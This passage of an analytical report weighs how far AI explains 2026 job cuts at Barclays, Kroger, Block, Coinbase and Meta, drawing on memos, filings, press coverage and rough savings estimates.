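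AI could still have made a further round of cuts possible. The easiest savings usually come first, and a bank that has already removed 5,000 jobs may struggle to find another 5,000 without some new way of working. Barclays also expects its savings to rise from about £700 million a year over the previous two years to more than £1.1 billion in 2027. But it has been spending more on restructuring as well, which could explain the increase without AI.

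Barclays is still testing some of its AI. Ingham reports that it is one of eight firms in the second round of a programme in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, helps companies test AI applications. The tests began in April and should finish by the end of the year, when the job cuts are also due to be complete. The cuts don't seem to depend on those applications, since Cross's explanation rested on developers' productivity, and tools that help programmers write code are already in wide use.

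In April, Vim Maru, who runs Barclays UK, had compared AI to the cash machine, saying that when cash machines arrived, staff moved to other work instead of losing their jobs. Some of the staff affected in 2026 may also find other posts inside the bank. But Cross presented developers' higher productivity as a reason to employ fewer of them.

AI probably accounts for a minority of the 5,000 job cuts, concentrated among developers, and Barclays would likely have made most of the other cuts without it.

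### Unite's objection and the duty to consult

Unite, a large British trade union with members at the bank, objected the same day. Sharon Graham, its general secretary, said that Barclays was "using AI as an excuse" to discard loyal staff and that employers should train people so they can keep their jobs as technology changes. Unite also said it was in urgent talks with the bank. Graham had made a similar complaint in 2023, though not about AI, when she accused Barclays of cutting jobs to add to its "massive profits".

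The chief executive's own answer partly supports Graham's charge of AI washing, because if simpler processes produced most of the savings, AI is not the main reason for the cuts. But "excuse" is too strong a word, since a bank that wanted to blame AI for the cuts would hardly have called it icing. Graham's proposed remedy, training, also depends on AI being a cause. It could help a developer whose job is changing because of new tools, but would do much less for someone whose job is going because the bank has merged two departments.

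British law gives Unite a way to press for details. An employer that proposes to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days must first consult the recognised union or elected staff representatives. Consultation must start at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect for 100 or more redundancies, and at least 30 days before for 20 to 99. The two sides must discuss how to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects. The employer must seek agreement in good faith but can go ahead without it. If it fails to consult properly, an employment tribunal can award each affected employee up to 180 days' pay, twice the limit before April 2026.

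The employer must also tell the representatives in writing why it proposes the dismissals, how many and what types of employees it proposes to dismiss, and how it will select them. Union officials may therefore learn more about AI's part in a particular team's cuts than shareholders did on the results call, though perhaps not much more, because a general phrase about efficient technology might satisfy the law.

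The consultation rules make the December deadline look hard to meet. If Barclays had opened a consultation over 100 or more jobs on 22 October, the first dismissals could not have taken effect until 6 December. Employers should also finish consulting before they give notice, and an employee with 12 years' service has a legal right to 12 weeks' notice. To cut 4,000 jobs by the end of the year, Barclays must have started many of the British consultations earlier, be paying people instead of giving them notice, or be relying on resignations and cuts abroad. It may be doing all of these. The consultation duty also applies to each establishment separately, so a few redundancies in each of many small offices might not trigger it.

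### Other banks

Several other banks have linked job cuts to AI, some more clearly than others. Chapman says DNB in Norway and Commerzbank in Germany have announced cuts "in parallel with a push into AI", which doesn't necessarily mean that AI caused them, and gives no numbers. Cailian Press reports that HSBC, another British bank, is considering up to 20,000 job cuts over the next few years, but the bank has not announced them.

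Standard Chartered, which plans to cut more than 15% of back-office roles by 2030, is the most useful comparison because it has given both a figure and a reason. Like Barclays, it named AI alongside older kinds of technology, in its case automation and advanced analytics, so neither bank's statement shows how many of the job cuts depend on AI.

The larger difference is the pace. Standard Chartered's target, spread over the years to 2030, comes to 3% to 4% of its back-office roles a year, which it could probably meet largely through attrition. It can also slow down if the software works less well than expected. Barclays is cutting 5% of its whole workforce in a single year. If its remaining developers are less productive than it expects, it will have to hire again, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did when it reversed some of its AI-related cuts.

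## Kroger: 3,000 office jobs over three years

Kroger is cutting 37% of its office jobs, a much larger share than Barclays, but over three years. Its chief executive, Greg Foran, cited too much bureaucracy and new technology. Bureaucracy probably explains more of the cuts, at least so far, because Kroger already cut about 1,000 office jobs in 2025 to simplify the company.

### The memo of 12 October

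Foran wrote to staff that Kroger had "more layers, more handoffs and more overhead than we need". Wells (2026) reports in *Kroger to cut 3K corporate jobs over the next 3 years* that the company would start telling people in the coming months which roles it would cut.

A layer is a level of management, and a handoff is the point where one team passes a task to another. Suppose a buyer wants to change the price of a yoghurt, and a pricing analyst, a regional office and a marketing team each check the request in turn. If Kroger lets the buyer make the change directly, it needs fewer people for those checks and no new software.

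Foran's other reason was technology. Ott (2026), in *Kroger to lay off 3,000 corporate employees over 3 years*, quotes his instruction to reduce duplicated work and "look closely at where work is best fit to be done". The last phrase may have little to do with AI. It could mean, for example, moving work to an outside contractor, which would cut jobs at Kroger but still leave people doing the work.

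Stan (2026) points out in *Kroger will cut 37% of its corporate workforce* that Foran did not say how many roles AI would replace. In the passages the press quoted, he wrote about "technology", and the link to AI came mostly from reporters. Ott reports that Kroger is ramping up its use of AI, and an editorial in The Blade, an Ohio newspaper, makes the link more bluntly in its title, *AI hits Kroger* (2026). They had some grounds, since Kroger had presented an AI strategy three weeks before the memo. But "technology" can also cover an ordinary ordering or payroll system, so the headlines are more definite than Foran was.

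Foran also announced the total before staff knew which roles would go. If Kroger had started from a list of tasks that software can now do, it would presumably have known which jobs included them. A round number spread over three years looks more like a savings target that departments have to meet, though Kroger may have a detailed list that it hasn't shared.

### Over a third of the office staff, under 1% of the company

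The 3,000 jobs are about 37% of Kroger's 8,200 corporate positions but only about 0.7% of its 409,000 total jobs, and some headlines confused the two percentages. The headline of Tilo (2026), *Kroger to cut about over a third of employees*, suggests that Kroger is dismissing at least 136,000 people, though his first sentence correctly applies the percentage to corporate employees. The 0.7% figure can also mislead, because it makes the plan sound trivial when it will probably change the work of nearly everyone in Kroger's offices.

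Kroger has about 2,700 stores and roughly three office employees per store. After the cuts, it would have fewer than two per store. *Kroger bets on lower prices and simpler deals to drive growth* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that the company plans to open 110 stores by 2029. Kroger also plans to buy Giant Eagle, a chain of 197 stores with its own office staff, some of whose work would overlap with that of Kroger's staff.

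The office work for each store therefore has to shrink by more than a third, or somebody has to do it faster. Kroger could stop doing some of the work, pass it to contractors or stores, ask the remaining 5,200 people to do more, or give it to software, which is the only option that would be task substitution.

The plan averages 1,000 job cuts a year, or about 12% of the current office workforce. That is much faster than the 3% to 4% a year that Standard Chartered plans for its back office. Kroger could still make many of the cuts through attrition. If 10% of office employees left each year and Kroger replaced none of them, about 2,200 would be gone after three years. In practice it would have to replace some, because people also leave jobs that the company wants to keep.

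### Which of Kroger's AI tools do office work?

In a press release on 22 September, Kroger (2026) outlined its AI strategy at GroceryShop, a trade conference in Las Vegas. Most of the tools Stan lists are for shoppers and store staff. The last row of the table lists a broader effort that Kroger described separately.

| Tool or project | Who mainly uses it | Office work it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
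| Demand forecasting | Staff who order stock | Estimating sales and correcting orders |
| Personalised savings | Shoppers | Choosing offers and planning campaigns |
| Meal planning and filling an online basket | Shoppers | Very little |
| AI agents that help store teams prioritise daily tasks | Store staff | Perhaps some coordination of stores |
| AI in business processes | Office staff | Possibly a lot, but Kroger has named no tasks |

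Demand forecasting comes closest to a named office task. Planners estimate how many strawberries each store will sell next week, and a planner who trusts the software's estimate can cover more stores or products. But better forecasts save a supermarket money mainly by reducing waste and empty shelves, so Kroger would want them even if they removed no planning jobs.

Using AI to personalise savings could reduce some marketing work, though much of that work was automated before the current AI tools existed. Around 95% of Kroger's sales are tied to a loyalty card, so there are too many households for staff to choose coupons by hand.

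The meal-planning tools are even less likely to explain the cuts, since they may bring in sales but don't do the work of office employees such as accountants or buyers. Kroger also relies on other companies for some of this technology. Chain Store Age reports that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, powers one set of AI shopping features, and CIO Dive reports that a personal shopping assistant uses Google's Gemini.

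The best evidence that Kroger is aiming AI at its offices is its appointment of Mahadevan as chief data and AI officer. CIO Dive reports that he will work with business leaders to add advanced AI to the company's processes. He will also develop agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. If these work, they could take over a good deal of routine office work by 2029. Kroger also plans to bring all its data and AI teams together under Mahadevan. That could remove some management jobs straight away, but through an ordinary reorganisation rather than because AI had taken over the work.

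Tilo reports that Yael Cosset, Kroger's chief digital officer, divides the use of AI into assisted, augmented and autonomous stages, and that the right one depends on risk, repeatability and the need for human judgement. "The goal is not autonomy everywhere," Cosset said. Entering a new product's details in a catalogue would suit autonomous software because the work is repetitive and easy to correct, whereas negotiating with a major supplier would not. Even assistance can lead to job cuts if it saves enough time, but Kroger hasn't published any figures on time saved in its offices.

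Budget reallocation doesn't explain Kroger's cuts very well either. Foran said the savings would go towards lower prices and store staff, although the company also says it is investing "aggressively" in technology and AI, and some of the payroll savings may end up there. Kroger is therefore one of the weaker entries on AP's list, which was meant to cover cuts linked to massive spending on AI.

### Why Kroger might have cut the jobs anyway

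Foran admitted that Kroger had lost market share to Walmart and Costco, according to *Kroger Is Spending $5 Billion to Cut Prices* (Ehsan, 2026). Ott says Kroger has also been losing customers to Amazon and the discount chains Aldi and Lidl.

In the second quarter of 2026, Kroger's identical sales, which leave out recently opened stores, fuel and pharmacy, rose by only 0.2%, compared with 3.4% a year earlier. Kroger has also lowered its target for the year, according to *Kroger plans to eliminate 3,000 corporate roles*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

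Foran told investors on 20 October that operating costs had grown faster than sales, which made it hard to cut prices while protecting profit margins. That gives a supermarket an obvious reason to look for savings in its offices, where cuts don't immediately empty shelves or lengthen queues.

Foran also told the investors that Kroger's promotions had become too complicated. Simplifying them is another way to reduce office work without AI. Staff have to negotiate every promotion with the supplier, enter it in the system, advertise it and deal with the mistakes, so Kroger would need fewer people if it ran fewer and simpler offers.

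Kroger's failed merger with Albertsons, another large supermarket chain, also partly explains the cuts. Kroger proposed the deal in 2022, and judges ruled against it after the Federal Trade Commission and two states sued. The trade publication Grocery Dive reports that Kroger held off on major cuts for nearly three years while it tried to complete the merger. So its offices may have stayed larger than they would have without the deal. Albertsons is also suing Kroger for a $600 million termination fee and billions of dollars more, which Kroger says it doesn't owe.

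Kroger began to catch up on corporate job cuts in 2025. TTNews' *Kroger Cuts 1,000 Corporate Jobs After Merger Collapse* dates the largest round to 26 August that year, when Ron Sargent was interim chief executive. The Reuters report gives June, which is when Kroger announced store closures. Kroger had already cut about 200 other positions in March, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Kroger announces corporate layoffs*.

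Sargent's explanation was very similar to Foran's. In a memo quoted on Zawya, he wrote about looking for ways to "simplify the organization" and "shift resources closer to our customers", and he promised to use the savings to lower prices. Many of the people who lost their jobs worked in the Technology & Digital division. AI coding tools could have contributed to those losses, but in the quoted passages he gives simplification as the reason.

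If Kroger's offices otherwise stayed about the same size, they had roughly 9,200 employees before August 2025, and the two rounds of cuts together would remove about 4,000 of them, or 43%. The first round, about a quarter of the total, came before Foran arrived and Kroger presented its AI strategy, so it is hard to see AI as the origin of the policy.

The second round may be three times as large because Kroger changed chief executives. Foran took over in February 2026, after running Walmart's American business from 2014 to 2019. He had no part in building Kroger's existing structure and knows how its biggest rival runs its offices. Investors seem to have wanted changes, since Fortune (2026) reports that the shares rose by as much as 8% on his first day.

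AI could also partly explain the size of the cut. Kroger might not plan to remove 37% of its office jobs if it didn't expect software to take over some of the work by 2029. Such anticipated substitution is the most plausible role for AI in the plan. Without AI, Kroger would probably still have made a large cut, but perhaps a smaller one.

### How much cheaper could the groceries get?

Kroger hasn't said how much the 3,000 job cuts will save. If each job costs $150,000 a year, including benefits and payroll taxes, the company would save $450 million a year once it has made all the cuts. Kroger's annual sales are roughly $150 billion, so the saving would be about 0.3% of sales.

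Changing the assumed cost per job makes little difference. The savings would be 20 cents at $100,000 per job and 40 cents at $200,000. Stan reports that an analyst also thought the savings might take only cents off a basket.

Kroger could make its price cuts more noticeable by concentrating them on fewer products. If it spent all $450 million on products that make up a tenth of its sales, it could lower their prices by 3%, or 12 cents on a $4 carton of ice cream. Foran complained that shoppers' perception of Kroger's prices had weakened. A few visible cuts on products that people compare between shops may improve that perception more than 30 cents spread over a whole trolley.

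The job cuts can also pay for only a small part of Kroger's plan to invest $5 billion in customer value, including lower prices, through 2029. If 1,000 jobs go at the start of each year from 2027 to 2029, the savings would be $150 million in the first year, $300 million in the second and $450 million in the third. The total would be $900 million, or 18% of the $5 billion, before severance pay.

*Kroger starts corporate job cuts* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that Kroger plans to fund the investment partly by cutting costs and partly by relying less on promotions. Shoppers will therefore pay for some of it. If a bag of coffee costs $5 in most weeks and $4 on offer, selling it for $4.50 all year lowers the normal price by 10%, but shoppers who always waited for the offer pay 50 cents more.

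Foran has also promised money for store employees, and whatever Kroger spends on them can't also go to lower prices. Divided among the roughly 400,000 people who work outside the corporate offices, $450 million would be about $1,100 each per year. Shareholders expect a share too, since Kroger has told them that adjusted earnings per share should grow by 7% to 11% a year from 2027 to 2029. Lower prices could help Kroger reach that target if they bring in enough extra customers, but some of the savings may become profit.

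### Investors, employees and the first layoff notices

Kroger's shares were down 1.6%, at $61.66, on the morning after the memo. An extra $450 million a year in profit would have been good news for shareholders, so the fall may mean they believed Foran's promise to spend the money on lowering prices. They may also have expected the cuts already, and one morning's trading isn't much evidence either way.

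Kroger's office employees have less influence over the plan than Barclays' British staff have over cuts at their bank. The United Food and Commercial Workers union represents many of Kroger's store workers, but office staff at American supermarkets rarely have a union. Store workers' interests also differ from those of office staff, because Foran has said that store workers will benefit from the savings.

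On 24 November, six weeks after the memo, a Kroger spokesperson confirmed that the company had sent layoff notices to some corporate employees. The spokesperson again said Kroger was simplifying operations and making "better use of technology" to lower prices and improve the shopping experience, but did not say how many people had received notices. Until Kroger gives a number, 3,000 is only the number of planned cuts, even if a monthly count of announced cuts includes all of them in October.

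The early date makes it less likely that AI agents have taken over the work of this first group. In September, Kroger was still describing some of its agents as under development, and a company usually needs time to test such software before it can replace people. It can remove a layer of managers much faster. Later rounds could depend more on AI, and the job titles would help show whether they do. If Kroger mostly dismisses managers and people whose work duplicates another team's, Foran's first reason will look like the main one. If it dismisses many planners, accountants and data-entry staff while the same work continues, the case that AI has taken over their tasks will be much stronger.

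## Block: two in five jobs cut, with AI named as the reason

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut more than 4,000 of its just over 10,000 jobs in February 2026 and gave AI as the main reason. Kroger's chief executive, by contrast, wrote about "technology" and mostly left it to reporters to mention AI. According to Tech Brew (2026), some analysts called Block's cut the largest by share of staff in the history of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. AI was probably a major reason for the cut, but more because of what Dorsey expected it to do than because it had already taken over the work of 4,000 people.

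### Dorsey's letter of 26 February

Block owns Square, which sells payment terminals and software to shops, and Cash App, which people use to send, save and borrow money. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey told investors that the company had had a strong year and would shrink to just under 6,000 people. His reason was that "intelligence tools" had changed what it means to build and run a company. He wrote that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building could "do more and do it better" and that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

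He didn't name the tools in that argument, but Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, pointed to one called goose when she spoke to Estrada (2026) for *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Goose is an AI agent that Block built on top of language models to carry out tasks such as drafting emails and automating workflows. Staff had used it for about 18 months.

Dorsey claimed task substitution when he wrote that Block was already seeing the gains, but a good part of the cut was anticipated substitution. Gizmodo reports that he also said Block could make the cuts slowly over the next few years or all at once. If Block could have waited years, some of the 4,000 must still have been doing work that the tools couldn't yet do. Ahuja similarly told investors on Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* that some automation projects were nearly complete and others were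 "earlier in their maturity".

There is little sign of budget reallocation. Block reported in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a regulatory filing from May, that it spent $154 million on property and equipment over 12 months, about 0.1% of what Microsoft spent in its last financial year. Block's software and cloud costs rose, but it also spent $636 million buying back its own shares in the first quarter. Dorsey made the boldest claim about AI of anyone on AP's list, but his company hardly fits the list's description of "massive spending on AI".

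### How much work could the tools do?

Ahuja's main evidence in February was that each engineer had shipped over 40% more code since September. If code is a fair measure of engineers' work, about 71 engineers could produce what 100 had before, and Block could cut about 29% of its engineers without losing output. It cut about 40% of its whole workforce, so each remaining employee would have to do about 67% more to keep output the same. The February figure doesn't support a cut that large even among engineers, and it doesn't measure the work of other employees, such as recruiters or lawyers.

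Ahuja also told Estrada that a model for judging lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build, now took a fraction of that time. This one project doesn't show how much time the tools save on other work.

The May filing contained much stronger numbers. By mid-April, each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to Block's live software as in January. An internal tool called Builderbot was making 15% of changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them. Problems after a change were over 40% less frequent in the first quarter than in the previous one, so the extra speed doesn't seem to have made the software less reliable.

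These figures would more than justify cutting 40% of the engineers if they measured work well. But engineers can make more changes by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and small changes are also less likely to break something. The average can also rise because slower engineers leave. If three engineers make two changes a week and two make seven, the average is four. When two of the slower engineers leave, it rises to more than five, although nobody is working faster.

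Still, Builderbot is the best evidence for Dorsey's claim, because it makes changes that somebody would otherwise have had to make. But its 15% share, which Block reported more than a month after announcing the cuts, is well below the 40% of jobs cut.

### Did Block have too many people?

Many critics thought Block was cutting jobs because it had hired too many people. Its workforce grew from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, according to *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* (Small, 2026). Even after the cut, Block has about 50% more people than in 2019.

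Block had been trying to limit its headcount for more than two years. The Decoder reports that Block set a limit of 12,000 employees in November 2023 and stayed under it in 2024 partly by merging teams that did the same work. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) describes rolling job cuts, often tied to annual performance reviews.

Block was already cutting jobs when Dorsey wrote his letter. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that smaller round on 7 February. Nineteen days later, the figure was about 40%. Block's tools can't have improved enough in that time to explain the difference. Either the early report covered only part of a larger plan, or Dorsey changed his mind about how far to go. In an April account in Fortune (2026), he reached the decision within three weeks, which favours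 a change of mind. Ahuja told Estrada that it was "not an overnight decision" and followed a two-year effort, but that could describe the work on the tools rather than the choice of how many jobs to cut.

The 10% plan gives a rough idea of what Block might have done without Dorsey's new view of AI. On that basis, Block would have cut about 1,000 of the jobs anyway, and the other 3,000 or so cuts resulted from that view. This estimate could easily be wrong, because AI may have influenced the smaller plan too, and Dorsey might have found another reason to cut more than 10%.

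Dorsey admitted on X that Block had over-hired during the pandemic. He blamed his own decision to build separate company structures for Square and Cash App. Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor, took this as a confession that disproved the AI explanation. CTech also cites a $68.1 million staff party in September 2025 as a sign of poor discipline.

But Dorsey also said that Block had corrected the double structure in mid-2024, and that blaming over-hiring overlooked how much more complicated lending and banking had made the company. Ahuja answered the critics by comparing gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019 and $1 million in 2025. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service. It is more useful than revenue for Block, which counts the full price of the bitcoin it sells as revenue but keeps only a small part. By this measure, Block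 was already leaner before the cut than before the hiring spree.

The comparison makes Block look somewhat better than it should. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, and lending accounts for more, because loans bring in gross profit without needing many staff. Block also deducts bad loans after calculating gross profit, so they don't reduce that figure. Even so, over-hiring is a weaker explanation for the cuts in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, though it remains a possible one.

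### Which teams shrank, and what employees said

Block's spending suggests that the cut fell more heavily on people who build products than on people who sell them. In the first quarter, product development costs, excluding restructuring charges, fell 9% from a year earlier because Block spent less on staff. Sales and marketing costs rose 22%, and the company expanded its field sales team. This fits Dorsey's explanation, since AI agents are better at writing code than at selling payment systems to restaurants, but it would also fit if Block still had too many product teams.

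Employees working on AI were not exempt from the cuts. Fortune (2026) reported that one employee lost her job weeks after joining Block to work on goose.

Employees who spoke publicly mostly doubted that the tools could do their work. The Guardian's *Current and former Block workers say AI can't do their jobs* (2026) draws on interviews with seven current and recently laid-off workers. Several said the tools were helpful but disputed that AI could replace people on this scale, and many thought Dorsey wanted to win back investors. One former product employee, called Mark in the article, said parts of his job needed human judgement and long-term vision. "You can't really AI that," he told the newspaper. Seven people are a small sample, and those who had just lost their jobs had reason to be angry, but they all knew the work better than investors did.

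Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who wasn't laid off, said publicly that Block had offered her a 75% pay rise to stay with the reduced team, but she left anyway. An offer that large suggests Block badly needed some of its remaining staff. This is consistent with Dorsey's account, because an employee who can do far more with AI is worth more to the company. But it could also mean that Block had cut too many jobs in her area and couldn't manage with fewer people.

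Some of the cuts were mistakes. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that about four people were back at work by mid-March, one of whom said that Block had blamed a "clerical error". Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs*, a summary of LinkedIn posts and a weak source, names a technical lead who got some teammates rehired after arguing that critical work was understaffed. In the April account, Dorsey admitted that the company had made mistakes in the cuts. Four people are 0.1% of those laid off, so the rehiring isn't comparable to the reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

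### Profits after the cut

Block has done well since February. The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. The figures come from Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026), 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026) and Block's May filing. Adjusted operating income excludes restructuring charges and legal provisions.

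| July to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2.66 billion | $3.24 billion | Up 22% |
| Losses on loans and payments | About $363 million | $602 million | Up 66% |
| All other costs (calculated) | About $1.82 billion | About $1.72 billion | Down 6% |
| Adjusted operating income | $480 million | $923 million | Up 92% |

Most of the $443 million improvement in the last row came from growth rather than from the company's smaller size. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and losses on loans and payments rose by about $240 million, so growth accounts for about $340 million of the improvement. Lower costs account for the other $100 million or so. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits almost all of the improvement to Cash App's lending.

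Other costs fell by only 6%, even though 40% of the staff had gone, because they include advertising and cloud services as well as pay, and Block had said in May that it would spend more on marketing. The job cuts also saved more than the drop in costs from 2025, because a growing company's costs would normally have risen. If they would otherwise have risen by 10%, the saving was closer to $290 million in the quarter.

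The cut explains little of Block's growth. Annual gross profit growth had already risen from 9% in early 2025 to 24% in the last quarter before the announcement, while Block still had over 10,000 people. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) treats rising gross profit alongside an 11% fall in product development spending as a sign that AI and automation are filling the gap left by staff. But a Cash App loan still earns money in 2026 even if the engineer who built the feature in 2024 has left. If Block lost people it needed, customers might not notice for a year or two, when new products arrive late or not at all.

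Gross profit per employee is even less informative. Block expects gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, or about $2.1 million for each of 6,000 employees, which would meet its target of $2 million. With 10,000 employees, the same profit would be about $1.26 million each. Most of the rise from $1 million therefore comes from the smaller headcount and would have happened whatever the reason for the cut.

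It would partly help to compare Block with a rival that had the same products and the same growth in lending but kept all its staff. If the rival launched more new products over the next two years, Block's cut would look harmful. If the two companies did equally well, Block evidently hadn't needed the 4,000 people, but investors still wouldn't know why. Dorsey would say that AI had taken over their work, while Malik could say that there had never been enough work for them. Under either explanation, Block would be profitable with 6,000 employees. Investors could tell which was right only if Block published what the departed teams used to do and who or what does that work now.

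Dorsey stands by his claim. In April he said acting early let Block treat people with "a lot more integrity". In the autumn he launched Builderlab, a platform that sells versions of Block's internal AI tools to other companies, and Block expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. That gives him a commercial reason to say the tools work, although Microsoft also sells AI and said it was not replacing the roles it cut in July.

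His prediction about other companies looks doubtful. The year he gave it ends in February 2027, and no other company on AP's list has announced a cut close to 40% of its total workforce.

### Why investors' reaction encourages companies to name AI

Block's shares had fallen 40% since early 2025, according to Small. On the evening of the announcement, they rose from $54.53 to nearly $69 (Kurtenbach, 2026). Block has about 600 million shares, so the rise added almost $9 billion to the company's value, or more than $2 million for each job cut.

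Investors could have paid that much without believing in AI. If each job cost Block $250,000 a year, the cut would save $1 billion a year before tax, and nine times the annual saving is not an extravagant price. Block also published strong results and raised its profit forecast on the same day, so nobody can tell how much of the jump in the share price was due to the mention of AI.

A chief executive still has a good reason to cite AI. An investor who hears that a company is dismissing two in five employees will want to know whether it can keep growing without them. The chief executive could answer that the company hired too many people, but he would look careless, whereas answering that AI lets fewer people do more makes him look far-sighted. The leadership adviser Stephen Miles responded this way in comments to Fortune (2026), calling the move "exceptionally executed" and praising Dorsey's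 courage.

Other chief executives could see that investors rewarded Block within hours, long before anyone could check whether the tools did the work. A company that exaggerated would have gained just as much at first, so a chief executive's statement about AI is weak evidence when investors are the audience. Dorsey may still have been sincere, since he cut far more deeply than he needed to for a good headline and would face the consequences if the tools failed.

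SmartArena's *Block* (2026) reports that the shares had reached $87.63 by 4 November, the day after the third-quarter results. Lending grew over the eight months between the two prices, so the later rise is even weaker evidence about the cut.

### Coinbase gave the market as a reason too

Coinbase announced on 5 May that it would cut about 14% of its staff, or just under 700 people. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, made a claim about engineers and AI similar to Dorsey's, but didn't give it as the only reason for the cuts. "Two forces are converging at the same time," he wrote, in a post quoted by Bloomberg's *Coinbase to Cut 14% of Staff, Citing Volatile Markets and AI* (2026).

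The other factor was the price of cryptocurrency. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) notes that Armstrong mentioned market conditions before AI. He wrote that Coinbase had plenty of capital but needed to adjust its costs in a "down market", according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase cuts staff by 14%, citing crypto market downturn and AI adoption* (2026). An exchange earns fees when people trade, and they trade less when prices slump. Block depends far less on crypto trading, because bitcoin brought in only 1.6% of its gross profit in the third quarter.

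Coinbase also laid off 18% of its employees during a slump in June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2026 cut is smaller, so the market alone could explain it.

Armstrong's remaining reason was the company's structure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* that Coinbase is replacing managers with "player-coaches", who lead a team while doing the same kind of work as its members. Nusca (2026) considers this the main motive. Removing managers doesn't require AI, as Kroger's memo showed. AI matters more to Armstrong's plan for some one-person teams, in which one employee does the work of an engineer, a designer and a product manager. Few people can do all three jobs well unaided, so if those teams succeed, it will be largely because of the AI tools.

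Armstrong's explanation is easier to believe than Dorsey's because it includes a reason that doesn't flatter the company, although he could hardly have left that reason out, since the price of bitcoin is public.

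## Meta: fewer staff and more spending on data centres

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on equipment in 2026, largely for AI. In May it laid off about 8,000 people, saying the cuts would help offset its other investments. This makes Meta the clearest example of budget reallocation on AP's list. But the savings from the layoffs are probably only about 5% of the increase in equipment spending, so they do more to protect Meta's profit margins than to pay for data centres.

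### What Meta told its staff

Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, announced the layoffs in an internal memo on 23 April, the day Microsoft announced its retirement programme. Meta would lay off about 10% of its staff on 20 May and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) quotes Gale as saying the cuts were meant to help the company run more efficiently and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making".

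Gale did not name AI in that sentence, but Wagner and Ford (2026) made the link in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*, and it is hard to see what else she could have meant. HCAMag's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce* (2026) reports that Meta then planned capital expenditure of $115–135 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. By the end of April, Meta had raised the range to $125–145 billion in its first-quarter results (Meta, 2026). The $10 billion increase is probably about three times what the layoffs save in a year.

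Meta also moved almost as many employees into AI work as it laid off. Two days before the layoffs, Gale told staff that 7,000 employees would join new groups working on products such as AI agents and apps, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

Meta's workforce has shrunk by more than the number of people it laid off. The company had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 (Meta, 2026). In its second-quarter results, it reported 75,472 at the end of June, but that figure included about 8,000 laid-off employees who had not yet left (Meta, 2026). Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees, 14% fewer than in December. The layoffs account for about 8,000 of the 11,400 drop, and most of the other employees presumably left and were not replaced.

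In June, Meta said it would make no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that it had made mistakes in the restructuring (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Mistakes During Meta's AI Restructuring*). A smaller cut followed in France, where Meta was preparing a voluntary departure plan in November for about 100 people, a third of its jobs there (Erculisse, 2026, *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France*). Erculisse's headline uses the French verb for laying people off, much as some headlines counted Microsoft's voluntary offers as layoffs. The plan doesn't strictly break the June promise, because it covers one country and employees can refuse.

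### The plan for AI to take over the work

A Reuters investigation based on internal documents, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found that Zuckerberg and his senior executives had drawn up a much larger restructuring in January, which Gale's memo did not mention. Under the plan, called Project OT for "Organisation Transformation", AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams of people would supervise them.

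The executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Some of those employees would move to new units, and others would lose their jobs in two waves, in May and November. One human resources executive expected the total cut to at least match Meta's cuts of around 25% three years earlier.

Zuckerberg changed course on the night of 19 May. Meta went ahead with the first layoffs the next day but stopped planning for the second wave. By then employees were in revolt because they believed the company's AI projects were partly meant to replace them. Internal data also suggested that the agents were not raising productivity as much as Meta had hoped, and some investors were asking what the company had to show for its spending.

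Other coverage focused on the technology. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, blamed AI that wasn't good enough, and Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, wrote that Meta cancelled the second wave when its agents underdelivered. That may have been the main reason, but the revolt could have stopped the plan even if the agents had worked well.

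So Meta expected AI to replace some workers' labour and also wanted to reallocate its budget, although its public explanation covered only the budget. This is the reverse of AI washing, since someone who read only Gale's memo would have underestimated how much Meta expected AI to do.

It is harder to say which motive mattered more for the 8,000 people laid off in May. Meta went ahead even though its agents were disappointing, but this is weak evidence that money was the main motive, because Zuckerberg changed his mind only hours beforehand, when it would have been difficult to cancel layoffs announced a month earlier.

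### Why data centres put pressure on other costs

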